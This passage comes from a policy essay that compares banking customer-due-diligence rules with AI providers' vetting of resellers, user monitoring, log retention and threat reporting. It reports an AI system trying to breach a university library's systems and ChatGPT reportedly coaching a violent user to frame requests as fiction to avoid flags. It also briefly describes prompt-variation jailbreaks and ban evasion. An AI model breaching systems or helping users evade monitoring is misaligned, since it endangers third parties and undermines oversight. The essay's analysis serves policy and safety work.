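It also showed that a provider can be ordered to apply a test for which it has no data. A bank generally knows where its customers come from, because it has to identify them. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every Fable 5 user in one evening. Ordinary identity checks might not have been enough, because a driving licence, which OpenAI accepts as identification, usually doesn't show its holder's citizenship. With better records, Anthropic could have cut off only its foreign customers, though these would have included people such as a Canadian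 engineer fixing a hospital's software in Texas.

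## Can a provider rely on checks made by a reseller or another firm?

Many people reach an AI model through another company, so the developer may know a lot about that company and nothing about the person using it. Banks also deal with customers through other firms. FATF distinguishes between reliance, outsourcing and correspondent banking, and the type of arrangement determines who must check the end customer and who is responsible for a mistake.

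### Reliance and outsourcing

The tile importer wants to lease a lorry from a finance company, and its bank has already identified the two sisters who own it. Under FATF's *Recommendation 17*, a country may let the finance company rely on the bank for every due diligence measure except ongoing monitoring. The finance company must meet three conditions:

- it obtains the necessary information from the bank immediately;
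- it takes steps to satisfy itself that the bank will supply copies of the documents on request, without delay;
- it satisfies itself that an authority regulates, supervises or monitors the bank for due diligence and record-keeping, and that the bank has measures in place to comply.

Countries should also consider country risk when deciding where the other firm may be based. The finance company keeps ultimate responsibility, so it can't excuse itself by blaming the bank if the bank missed the uncle who really controls the importer.

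In outsourcing, a vendor does the checks under the finance company's control and follows its procedures. The bank in the first example, by contrast, had its own relationship with the importer and used its own procedures. Recommendation 17 doesn't apply to outsourcing, so the vendor need not be a supervised financial firm. The Central Bank of the UAE lets insurers outsource ongoing monitoring but doesn't let them rely on a third party for it.

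### Correspondent banking

The importer now owes a supplier $50,000. Its bank can't settle dollar payments itself, so it pays through an account it holds at a larger bank in New York. The New York bank is called the correspondent, and the importer's bank is called the respondent. The correspondent handles the importer's money even though the importer is not its customer.

Recommendation 13 requires checks on these cross-border relationships in addition to the ordinary ones. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) explains that the correspondent must identify the respondent and its owners and find out what kinds of customers it serves. The correspondent must also look into the respondent's reputation and the quality of its supervision, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from its own senior management. Simplified due diligence is never appropriate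 for these relationships.

The correspondent must not deal with a shell bank, which has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and doesn't belong to a properly supervised group. A local agent or a few junior staff don't count as a physical presence. The correspondent must also verify that the respondent doesn't let shell banks use its accounts.

Other customers can be further removed from the correspondent. For example, a small savings bank with no correspondent of its own might send dollar payments through the importer's bank. This is called nesting. FATF allows it if the respondent discloses it and the correspondent understands where the nested banks operate and how the respondent controls the risk. The correspondent also needs a way to detect undisclosed nesting.

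With a payable-through account, the importer could write cheques directly on the New York account. This gives the end customer more freedom, so FATF sets extra requirements for the correspondent. It must be able to identify the people who use the account, satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them, and obtain their individual records on request.

FATF clarified in 2016 that the correspondent does not have to do due diligence on each of the respondent's customers for ordinary correspondent accounts. The phrase "know your customer's customer" had caused confusion, and banks were closing correspondent accounts, partly because of compliance costs. If a payment looks odd, the correspondent should ask the respondent about it, and may ask who owns the customer or where the money came from. American regulators took the same position that August, according to JD Supra's *Treasury and Other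 Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts*.

It would hardly be practical for a large correspondent bank to check its respondents' customers itself. It may serve thousands of banks, and 1,000 banks with 100,000 customers each would give it 100 million people to check. FATF's approach avoids this, but it makes the correspondent depend on the respondent to answer honestly.

| | Reliance | Outsourcing | Correspondent banking |
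|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the end customer? | Another firm, for its own purposes | A vendor, on the institution's behalf | The respondent |
| Whose procedures apply? | The other firm's | The institution's | The respondent's |
| Must the other firm have a supervisor? | Yes | Not under Recommendation 17 | The correspondent must assess the quality of supervision and refuse shell banks |
| Who answers for the checks? | The institution that relies on them | The institution | The respondent for its customers; the correspondent for its checks on the respondent |

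### €200 billion through an Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007, including its Estonian business, which became a Danske branch in 2008. At any one time, the branch had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers in a special portfolio for people and companies outside Estonia, many of them from Russia and other former Soviet states.

Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) puts the total flow through these customers' accounts from 2007 to 2015 at about €200 billion. This is not an estimate of how much they laundered. The investigators expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but had not examined them one by one. They had reviewed about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most warning signs, and considered the vast majority suspicious. Danske's board ordered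 the investigation. The law firm also advised the bank on other matters and did not present its work as fully independent.

Many of the customers wanted to move dollars, so the branch needed accounts at American banks. About $160 billion passed through three of these banks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as part of its guilty plea. The American banks had asked about the branch's customers, its controls and particular transactions, as FATF would expect, but Danske misled them about all three.

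Danske had received warnings from the start. In 2007 Russia's central bank told Danske about transactions of "doubtful origin" worth billions of roubles a month, and Estonia's financial supervisor criticised the branch's controls. In 2008 Danske cancelled a plan to move the branch onto the group's computer system because it would cost too much, so head office could not monitor the branch's customers and payments as it did elsewhere.

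Some of the branch's customers were intermediaries that moved money for clients of their own. An American bank might therefore be handling a payment for an intermediary's client. In an October 2013 memo, the branch admitted that it didn't fully know who the intermediaries' clients were. Bruun & Hjejle found that an earlier draft had also mentioned that the arrangement could be used for money laundering, and that a branch manager had those words taken out.

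A compliance official at head office pointed out that many of the intermediaries had no supervisor, so Danske could not rely on their checks. He suggested that Danske have someone independent review the branch's controls, but it did not do so at the time.

### What the correspondents did

Deutsche Bank opened an account for the branch in October 2007 and gave it a high-risk score of eight out of ten. By June 2008, Deutsche's systems were raising more alerts about customers with Russian connections, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services (2020). At a meeting in New York, the branch's representatives assured Deutsche's executives that it was winding the portfolio down, but the number of non-resident accounts then rose.

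Deutsche raised its score for the branch to nine and then, in 2010, to ten, but kept the account for five more years. Bloomberg's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020) reports that Deutsche feared for its wider relationship with Danske. The risk score was right from the first month, but it failed because even the highest possible score did not force Deutsche to decide whether to keep the account.

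In 2008, one of the American banks in the criminal case warned the branch against rearranging clients' activities in a way that avoided the bank's monitoring. In April 2013 the bank noted internally that the portfolio lacked transparency and included financial intermediaries. The branch falsely assured the bank that it monitored payments automatically, visited clients and banned third-party agents.

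JPMorgan asked to end its relationship with the branch that summer, according to a list of evidence in an order from the Danish courts. The business that worried the branch's correspondents was also very profitable. Russian customers made up 8% of the branch's customer base in 2012 but produced 35% of its profit, according to GlobeNewswire. After JPMorgan left, another correspondent apparently agreed to take the branch on, so the payments continued even though a more cautious bank had withdrawn.

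In July 2015 the correspondent that cleared most of the branch's dollar payments refused to continue with the portfolio. Danske then gave it a list of 30 customers with significant dollar payments, and the correspondent reviewed ten of them. It was uncomfortable with four, worried about the customers that another five did business with, and found only one "okay". The correspondent learned more from reviewing these ten customers than the other correspondents had learned from years of general assurances.

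Danske closed nearly all the accounts by the end of 2015, after losing its dollar correspondents and receiving a highly critical report from Estonia's supervisor. Deutsche ended its relationship in October 2015. German prosecutors later closed a criminal investigation for lack of evidence (the law firm Willkie, 2020), but in 2023 the US Federal Reserve fined Deutsche $46.2 million over its handling of the relationship (Willkie, 2023). FATF's rules did not require Deutsche to check each of the branch's customers, but they did not excuse it from acting on what it learned about the branch.

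### Which arrangement does AI access resemble?

A developer that sells its model through a cloud platform usually lets the platform sign up customers and take payment. If the platform checks customers under its own rules and the developer accepts the result, the developer is relying on the platform without the supervision that FATF requires. If the developer writes the rules and can inspect how the platform applies them, the arrangement is closer to outsourcing. The same platform could be in either position, depending on its contract with the developer.

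The developer may also see less than a correspondent bank does. A correspondent processes every payment itself and normally receives some information about the sender and the recipient. When a platform runs the model and keeps the records, the developer may see neither the user's name nor the request. This helps explain why OpenAI warned of limits on its more permissive security models for customers who connect through another company's platform.

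An application built on a developer's API is more like a respondent bank. For example, a company might use a model to summarise tenancy agreements for 200,000 renters. The company is the developer's customer, and the developer can read the requests without knowing which renter sent them. If the application accepts only tenancy agreements and returns only summaries, the renters can do little harm with it. If it passes whatever they type to the model, it works like a payable-through account, and the developer has good reason to ask for similar protections, including a way to identify individual users.

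OpenAI's approved partners may use its security models in services for their own clients. Suppose a partner tests a hospital's network. If only the partner's staff operate the model, the hospital doesn't get access to it. The partner still needs to confirm that a client owns the network to be tested, because a front company could hire an honest security firm to break into someone else's. If the client's employees can send requests to the model themselves, the partner has in effect admitted new users, and OpenAI's approval of the partner doesn't establish who those users are. What the partner must check, record and hand over depends on its contract with OpenAI.

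Persona's identity checks for OpenAI are closest to outsourcing. Persona examines the applicants, but OpenAI decides what access to give those who pass. By FATF's reasoning, OpenAI would be responsible if Persona missed a forged passport. If Persona instead reused a check it had done for a dating site, OpenAI would be relying on the dating site's standards, which might be too weak for software that can attack computer networks.

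The proxy services in Anthropic's distillation case resemble undisclosed nesting because they hid who their customers were. Contracts with authorised resellers don't help against a proxy that conceals its reselling, so a provider needs to look for signs of resale in its traffic, as FATF expects correspondent banks to look for signs of nesting in payments.

### The American proposal for cloud resellers

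In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, each company would have had to run a customer identification programme, verify its foreign customers and make sure that its foreign resellers ran such programmes too. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that the checks would have extended to the customers' beneficial owners.

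Companies and their resellers would also have to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would have one year after the rule became final to set up their identification programmes, according to Mondaq.

The proposal carried out two presidential orders, Donald Trump's of January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and Joe Biden's of October 2023 on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reports on AI training but left his own earlier order in place. Public comments closed in April 2024. The proposal is not binding unless the Commerce Department issues a final rule, which it does not appear to have done by late 2026.

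The Commerce Department's proposal is still useful as a model. American officials would find it hard to supervise a small reseller in another country, so the proposal made the American company responsible for the reseller's programme. Recommendation 17 lets one firm rely on another because a public authority supervises both, whereas the Commerce Department would have supervised only the American company and left it to supervise the reseller.

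Like other checks on computing power, though, the rule would not clearly have reached someone who only sends questions to a finished model.

### What could replace supervision?

A bank supervisor can demand a firm's files, visit its offices and punish it. An AI developer can get the first two powers by contract, and it can cut off a reseller that breaks the rules. How well this substitutes for supervision depends on how well the developer uses these powers. Supervision can also fail, as it did at the Danske branch, which had supervisors in both Estonia and Denmark. In 2012 the Danish authority sent the US Federal Reserve a statement of support that relied on the bank's own plans and progress report.

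Danske's internal auditors gave the branch the best of four ratings in November 2012. In early 2014, after a whistleblower complained, auditors from outside the branch found within a few days that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information in their files. A developer should therefore choose the auditor itself and have the auditor read customer files. Good written procedures show very little, since the Danske branch had them too.

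The auditor should also pick the files at random. If a share *b* of a reseller's customers have bad files, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

If half the files are bad, a sample of ten will almost certainly include a bad one. The chance falls below 10% when only 1% of files are bad, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. Checking a small sample takes little work and can identify a reseller that hardly checks anyone, but it will probably miss the few dangerous customers of a careful reseller.

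A right to customer information is little use if the other firm can refuse to provide it. Deutsche Bank served FBME, a bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, and cleared more than $618 billion in dollar transactions for it. In 2007 Deutsche asked about one of FBME's corporate clients. FBME replied that it had identified the owner but could not give the name without breaking Cypriot confidentiality law, and Deutsche continued to serve FBME. The New York State Department of Financial Services reports that the US government later traced the company to a Russian businessman linked to a Syrian weapons research facility.

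An AI developer could reduce this problem by requiring resellers to get each customer's consent to disclosure before granting access. The contract could also provide for suspending a customer if the reseller doesn't answer a request for information within a few days. These terms would matter most for resellers in countries with strict confidentiality laws, though consent might still not be enough there.

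**Consequences for false answers.** Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud, based on what it had told the American banks. Dawson and Leotta (2023), in *United States v. Danske Bank*, call this a new and evolving theory of liability. They argue that it could apply to a foreign bank with no presence in the United States, because such banks regularly give their correspondents detailed statements about their controls. AI developers could ask resellers for similar statements, which would make a lie easier to prove. But because developers aren't banks, they would probably have to rely on contract law or a more general fraud law, and suing a small reseller abroad may not be worth the cost.

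A reseller could attach a code to each user's requests, the same one every time. It would keep the user's name and reveal it only if the AI developer had a good reason to ask. If one of an application's 200,000 users asked about explosives, the developer could see that the requests came from a single user and block that user without shutting down the whole application.

But the reseller assigns the codes, so a dishonest reseller could split one customer's requests among 1,000 codes so that none showed heavy use, much as the Danske branch rearranged its clients' activities. Identifiers are therefore useful for supervising an honest reseller's users, but they can't establish that the reseller is honest. The auditor has to check that by comparing some of the codes with real customer records. Even if every reseller is honest, one person who uses three applications will have three different codes.

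A developer's strongest power is to end the relationship, but it may hesitate to do so for the same reason Deutsche did. A large cloud platform may bring in much of the developer's revenue and also supply its computing power, so a threat to leave would not be very credible. Small resellers are easier to drop, but they can move to a competing developer, as the Danske branch apparently found another correspondent in 2013. Two banks that deal with the same respondent may share a supervisor who can see both relationships. AI developers would have to warn each other directly, and would need to be sure of their evidence before telling a competitor that a reseller was dishonest.

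## What must happen after a customer has been admitted?

The tile importer's two sisters gave their bank sensible answers when they opened the account. The bank finds out whether those answers were true by watching what the company does afterwards. FATF requires banks to do this monitoring, keep records and report suspicions. AI providers monitor their customers too, but they mostly decide for themselves which records to keep and whom to tell about their suspicions.

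### Comparing the account with its profile

If the sisters said they would pay Spanish factories about $40,000 a month, the bank compares the company's payments with that profile. FATF tells banks to examine complex or unusually large transactions, and unusual patterns of transactions, that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose.

The profile also goes out of date between updates, which the EU regulation requires every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for the rest. If a company changes hands at a random point in the cycle, the bank's next review is on average six months away with annual reviews and two and a half years away with five-year reviews.

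A review can move a customer to a higher or lower tier. If the bank learned that the sisters had sold 30% of the company to a foreign minister, it would have to begin enhanced due diligence even if the payments looked the same. A company that the bank rated as higher risk because it was new may need only standard checks after several years of ordinary trade.

### From an odd payment to a report

One March, $180,000 arrives in the importer's account from a company it has never dealt with. The next day the importer sends $175,000 to a jewellery dealer abroad. The bank's software raises an alert, because the payment is more than four times the usual monthly total and the recipient has no obvious connection with tiles.

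An analyst notices that the importer kept $5,000, which could be a fee for passing the money on. There are also innocent explanations, such as the sisters having sold a warehouse and bought gold leaf for luxury tiles. The analyst asks for an invoice, as is normal for an unusual payment, and the importer sends one for "ceramic samples".

The bank now has to make a suspicious transaction report. Under Recommendation 20, it must report promptly if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime or is related to terrorist financing. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, and because reasonable grounds are enough, the analyst can't avoid the duty by choosing not to think about the invoice.

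The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit. FATF requires countries to let this unit ask the bank for more information and consult financial, administrative and law enforcement records. The unit might find that two other banks have reported the same jewellery dealer, which the importer's bank could not have known.

Meanwhile, the bank moves the importer from standard to enhanced due diligence. A senior manager decides whether to keep the account, and staff begin to review its payments every month. But if the bank asks the sisters about the source of their wealth a week after asking for the invoice, they may guess what has happened, so for now the analyst relies on public records and the bank's own files.

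Filing a report doesn't in itself oblige the bank to close the account. Closing it would probably alert the sisters, and the authorities would lose sight of the money. Keeping it open might let more criminal money through.

If the bank does close the account, it must keep the customer's file, including the analyst's notes, for at least five more years. It must also keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct each payment as evidence. Police who begin investigating the jewellery dealer three years later can still trace the $175,000.

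### Secrecy, protection and sharing

The rule against tipping off requires the bank to keep its report secret. If the sisters ask why a payment is late, the employee who answers can't mention the report.

The law must also protect people who report in good faith. If the importer really was buying gold leaf and had sent the wrong invoice, it might want to sue the bank for breaching confidentiality. Recommendation 21 protects the bank and its staff from civil and criminal liability for the disclosure, even if they didn't know exactly what crime they suspected and even if nobody committed one.

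The ban on tipping off makes it harder for banks to warn each other. FATF requires financial groups to share information internally and does not intend the ban to prevent this. Sharing between unrelated banks depends more on national law.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Both must register with the Treasury's FinCEN, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. If they do, the law protects them from civil liability for sharing it. If the importer's bank and the jewellery dealer's bank were both American and registered, the first could ask what happened to the $175,000, and the second could reply that the dealer sent it to another country within an hour. But neither could normally reveal whether it had filed a report.

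Privacy law can hinder such exchanges. AFME represents banks in Europe's financial markets, and its *Comments on the draft guidance for private sector information sharing* lists exemptions that banks may need. These include exemptions from customers' rights to have data deleted and to know how a bank is using it, because a customer who can demand to see everything could find out that they are under suspicion.

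### What AI providers watch and keep

OpenAI described a similar process in August 2025. Its software picks out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and a small team reads them. The team can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, to respect users' privacy.

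An ordinary ChatGPT user has never told OpenAI what they intend to do with the model, so OpenAI has no profile like the importer's. It can only compare the conversation with its list of prohibited uses. Organisations in its Daybreak programme may have to describe their planned work, so OpenAI knows more about them. If a hospital's security team began probing a power company's systems, OpenAI would have good reason to ask why.

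A provider has to store requests to compare them over time. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability. The change affected business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and each might look like a harmless failure on its own.

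By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can also get logs of access to their data. If those logs include safety reviews, a customer could learn that it is under suspicion. In banking, the rule against tipping off is meant to prevent this.

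Businesses objected to the 30-day retention rule because they wanted to use the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from the rule. The headline overstates the change. In late November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still required 30 days' retention by default, unless the company expressly authorised an exception. One basis for an exception is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new system under which customers keep the records on their own servers or with a cloud provider.

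Anthropic's thirty-day retention period is very short by banking standards. If an attacker asks one half of a dangerous question on 1 July and the other half on 5 August, Anthropic will have deleted the first half before the second arrives, unless its software flagged the first, in which case Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. Anthropic therefore has to notice a problem early, whereas a bank can go back through years of payments that looked harmless at the time.

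AI providers should not necessarily copy the five-year rule, because a chat log may describe a person's illness where a bank's records would show only a payment to a clinic. The five-year rule sets a minimum, but a New Jersey bill would set a maximum of two years for storing chat logs, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Neither house had passed the bill when the article appeared.

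### The account OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI banned the account but decided that the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referring an account to the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

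The attacker got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

Mother Jones, an American magazine, later reported that ChatGPT had advised her through the second account to describe violent situations as fictional so that OpenAI would not flag her again. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*. If the report is right, the ban tipped her off to OpenAI's monitoring and led her to change how she wrote, without alerting the police.

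O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the first account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister also wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI could reconsider only the messages it had kept.

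A bank's threshold for reporting, reasonable grounds to suspect, is lower than OpenAI's was, but the bank's report goes to a financial intelligence unit, where analysts can compare a weak suspicion with other records and do nothing more. If an AI company sends the same weak suspicion straight to the police, officers may go to the user's home. OpenAI therefore had a reason to set a higher threshold, although nobody outside the company had agreed to it.

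### Safety incidents and suspicious users

Several recent laws require AI companies to report safety incidents, in which their own systems fail or behave dangerously. In one such incident, in May 2026, an OpenAI system tried to breach the University of New Mexico's digital library. The university and the state's justice department found out from a newspaper four months later, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in* (2026). A company can report such an incident without accusing a customer of anything.

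A report about a suspicious user names a person who may be innocent, so secrecy and protection for good-faith reports matter much more. Most of the new rules leave such reports out:

| Measure | Status | Safety incidents | Suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No reporting duty |
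| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | No reporting duty |
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | No reporting duty |
| New Mexico bill | Planned for the session starting in January 2027 | Report loss of control within 24 hours | Data centres would report anomalous use by AI companies |
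| Canada's Bill C-34 | Not yet law in late September 2026 | Published safety plans | Crisis intervention, but no duty to report to police |

Of the proposals in the table, only New Mexico's covers both kinds of report, though the customers that data centres would report under it are AI developers, not chatbot users.

Under the Canadian bill, a chatbot service would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) contrasts the bill's transparency rules with a duty to report incidents. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a civil liberties group's column in The Epoch Times, predicts that companies would give the police more conversations anyway, for fear of fines of up to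 3% of global revenue. That could happen, but the bill gives a defence to companies that took due care.

American federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material but not conversations that suggest violence, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. Nor does it require them to report most questions about biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI banned users over such questions without telling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

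The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring services that host users' content to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this duty applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

A court might also create a duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to think a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior (2026), in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, considers extending this reasoning to AI companies. The law professor Bryan Choi points out in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that under current law a chatbot doesn't have the special relationship with a user that a therapist has with a patient.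 British Columbia's government and survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI for negligence, so a Canadian court may have to consider similar questions.

American law lets communications providers disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. This exception is much narrower than the protection banks have, because it doesn't cover a suspicion that builds up slowly.

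### Can a banned user move to a rival?

A banned user can usually open an account with another developer. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, after being banned, opened another account with the same one. A bank customer who is asked awkward questions can also move to another bank, but section 314(b) allows the old bank to share its concerns with the new one.

AI developers have a looser arrangement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A developer that receives a description of a new attack can block it without knowing who used it, but the description does little to stop a banned person from signing up with another developer and making ordinary requests.

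Developers could share names instead, but one company's mistake might then shut an innocent person out of every major model. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may also violate antitrust law. An exemption could solve that problem, but Senator Josh Hawley has rejected the idea and accused the companies of "colluding", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

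Developers also publish reports about misuse. Every competitor could learn what to look for from Anthropic's post about the three Chinese companies and their 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but the three companies could read it too. A bank could not publish a similar report about the tile importer. For AI, publication makes more sense once the developer has closed the accounts and has little left to gain from investigating in secret.

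### Would a financial intelligence unit for AI help?

An independent body could combine reports from several developers and decide which to pass to the police. Supporters hope it could assess threats and manage data sharing while protecting users' anonymity.

Robert Diab, a law professor, objects to the comparison with banks. Chatbots process a huge amount of fictional, emotional and hypothetical talk about violence every day, and the company rarely knows enough about the user to tell it from a real plan. Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police and mental health services already knew a great deal about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, while OpenAI had only her conversations. He expects that a legal duty to report threats would produce too many reports, and banks' high false alarm rates suggest he is right.

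His point about Tumbler Ridge also supports having a central body, because neither the company nor the police had all the information. Analysts with access to both sets of records might have judged the danger better, though nobody knows whether they would have prevented the attack. Diab replies that even an independent body would depend on companies monitoring and interpreting private conversations on a large scale.

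Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the same rule could spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. Other critics worry that software will flag minorities' speech more often, or that people will stop using chatbots to talk about their mental health. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that a credible threat becomes apparent only from behaviour across several sessions. If so, providers would have to store more user data to reduce errors, which would make the privacy problem worse.

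Giansante replies that banks and health professionals can't set their own reporting thresholds, and that AI companies shouldn't either. Companies already read some conversations and refer some users to law enforcement. Without a legal duty to report, that monitoring continues under rules each company writes for itself. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described to ChatGPT his plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her.

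Geist instead proposes making companies publish their thresholds and the number of users they report each year. This would cost little, and FATF already requires countries to keep statistics on suspicious transaction reports. Disclosure would show whether a company reports ten users a year or 10,000, but not whether it reports the right ones.

A central body would work best if it began with the restricted models. Customers of a programme like Daybreak Red are far fewer than those of unrestricted models, and they are organisations that have stated their purpose and accepted monitoring, so a developer can judge their requests against a profile, as a bank does. If a security firm with permission to test a hospital began asking how to shut down a water plant, the model's developer would have a specific suspicion to report, and the central body could check whether the firm had approached other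 developers too.

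## How do regulators judge a due diligence programme after it has failed?

Regulators often examine a bank's controls most closely after a criminal has got past them, so they know something the bank's staff didn't know at the time. But the legal tests concern how the bank behaved, so a clever launderer can fool a bank that has done nothing wrong. To impose its large civil penalties, FinCEN has to show that a firm broke the Bank Secrecy Act wilfully, which includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British banks, asks whether a firm took reasonable steps to organise its affairs responsibly, with adequate systems for managing risk.

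### TD Bank's flat budget

In 2013, FinCEN penalised TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, for failing to report transactions in a Ponzi scheme. The bank kept its compliance spending low over the next decade. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the two executives in charge of its anti-money laundering work listed developing the programme "within a flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment, and claimed they had done so without exceeding the level of risk the bank had chosen to accept.

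The bank's own figures suggested otherwise. In 2016 the head of its investigations unit told senior managers that the unit was more than a dozen employees short, but recommended waiting to hire. Until 2019, reports to the boards of TD and its American parent consistently showed parts of the unit in "red", meaning they had a significant backlog. In 2022 the bank had fewer anti-money laundering staff than in 2020, although the number of alerts was still rising.

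Criminals benefited from this. Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to money laundering, moved more than $400 million through TD between 2017 and 2021, mostly in cash that he often carried into branches in bags. The bank filed over 500 reports of these cash transactions without identifying him, according to FinCEN. TD also processed over $300 million for a second Ponzi scheme. It began reporting the scheme only after law enforcement inquired, and its first reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

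In October 2024 TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion in total to the Justice Department and three regulators, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*. The Justice Department's share was $1.89 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains that the department based its share on the maximum fine of $500,000 for each day without a working programme, which it had never sought before. Counting from January 2014 to October 2023 gives about $1.8 billion. The calculation therefore depends on how long TD neglected its programme, and Sze's use of the bank did not affect it.

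The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, blamed TD's "persistent prioritization of growth over controls" (OCC (2024)). It fined the bank $450 million and capped its assets at their level on 30 September 2024. The cap stops growth directly, whereas a bank may treat a fine as a cost of growing quickly.

TD admitted the facts in its guilty pleas and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

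### Monzo's British customers

Monzo, a British app-based bank, had a policy of serving only UK residents. In early 2019 it stopped requiring new personal customers to pass an address check. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The bank later accepted that it couldn't confirm that all its customers lived in the UK.

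Monzo dropped the check because about 20% of its existing customers had failed it, and the bank concluded that failure was not a reliable sign of criminal intent. Its own data were less clear, since 47% of the customers it then considered higher risk had failed. Monzo needed the check anyway to find out whether a customer lived in the country.

The FCA had also warned Monzo that it lacked information on its customers. In December 2017 the FCA wrote that it had seen limited evidence of Monzo trying to understand what customers wanted their accounts for, and asked how the bank's monitoring could produce meaningful results without knowing this. Monzo replied that it would reconsider how much to ask customers at the start and how much to learn later. Over the next two years, three internal reports raised the same problem, and one called it a "regulatory breach". Monzo still did not collect the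 information. An outside reviewer examined 30 customer files in 2020 and found nothing in any of them about the intended purpose of the account.

In 2016, before Monzo offered current accounts, an outside consultant called its policies adequate for its size and complexity. Monzo then grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The FCA did not dispute the consultant's assessment, but found that Monzo's controls had failed to keep pace with its growth.

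In August 2020 Monzo agreed to a formal requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers. Because the bank had no clear definition of high risk, the FCA attached 19 criteria. Monzo did not implement them all properly or test whether it was complying. By June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the requirement, including 26,325 for high-risk customers.

The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million, reduced from £30.1 million because the bank settled early. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025) reports that the FCA had added £10 million for deterrence because Monzo repeatedly breached the requirement. That part of the fine doesn't depend on whether any of the 33,039 accounts belonged to a criminal.

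### Known gaps at Nationwide and UBS

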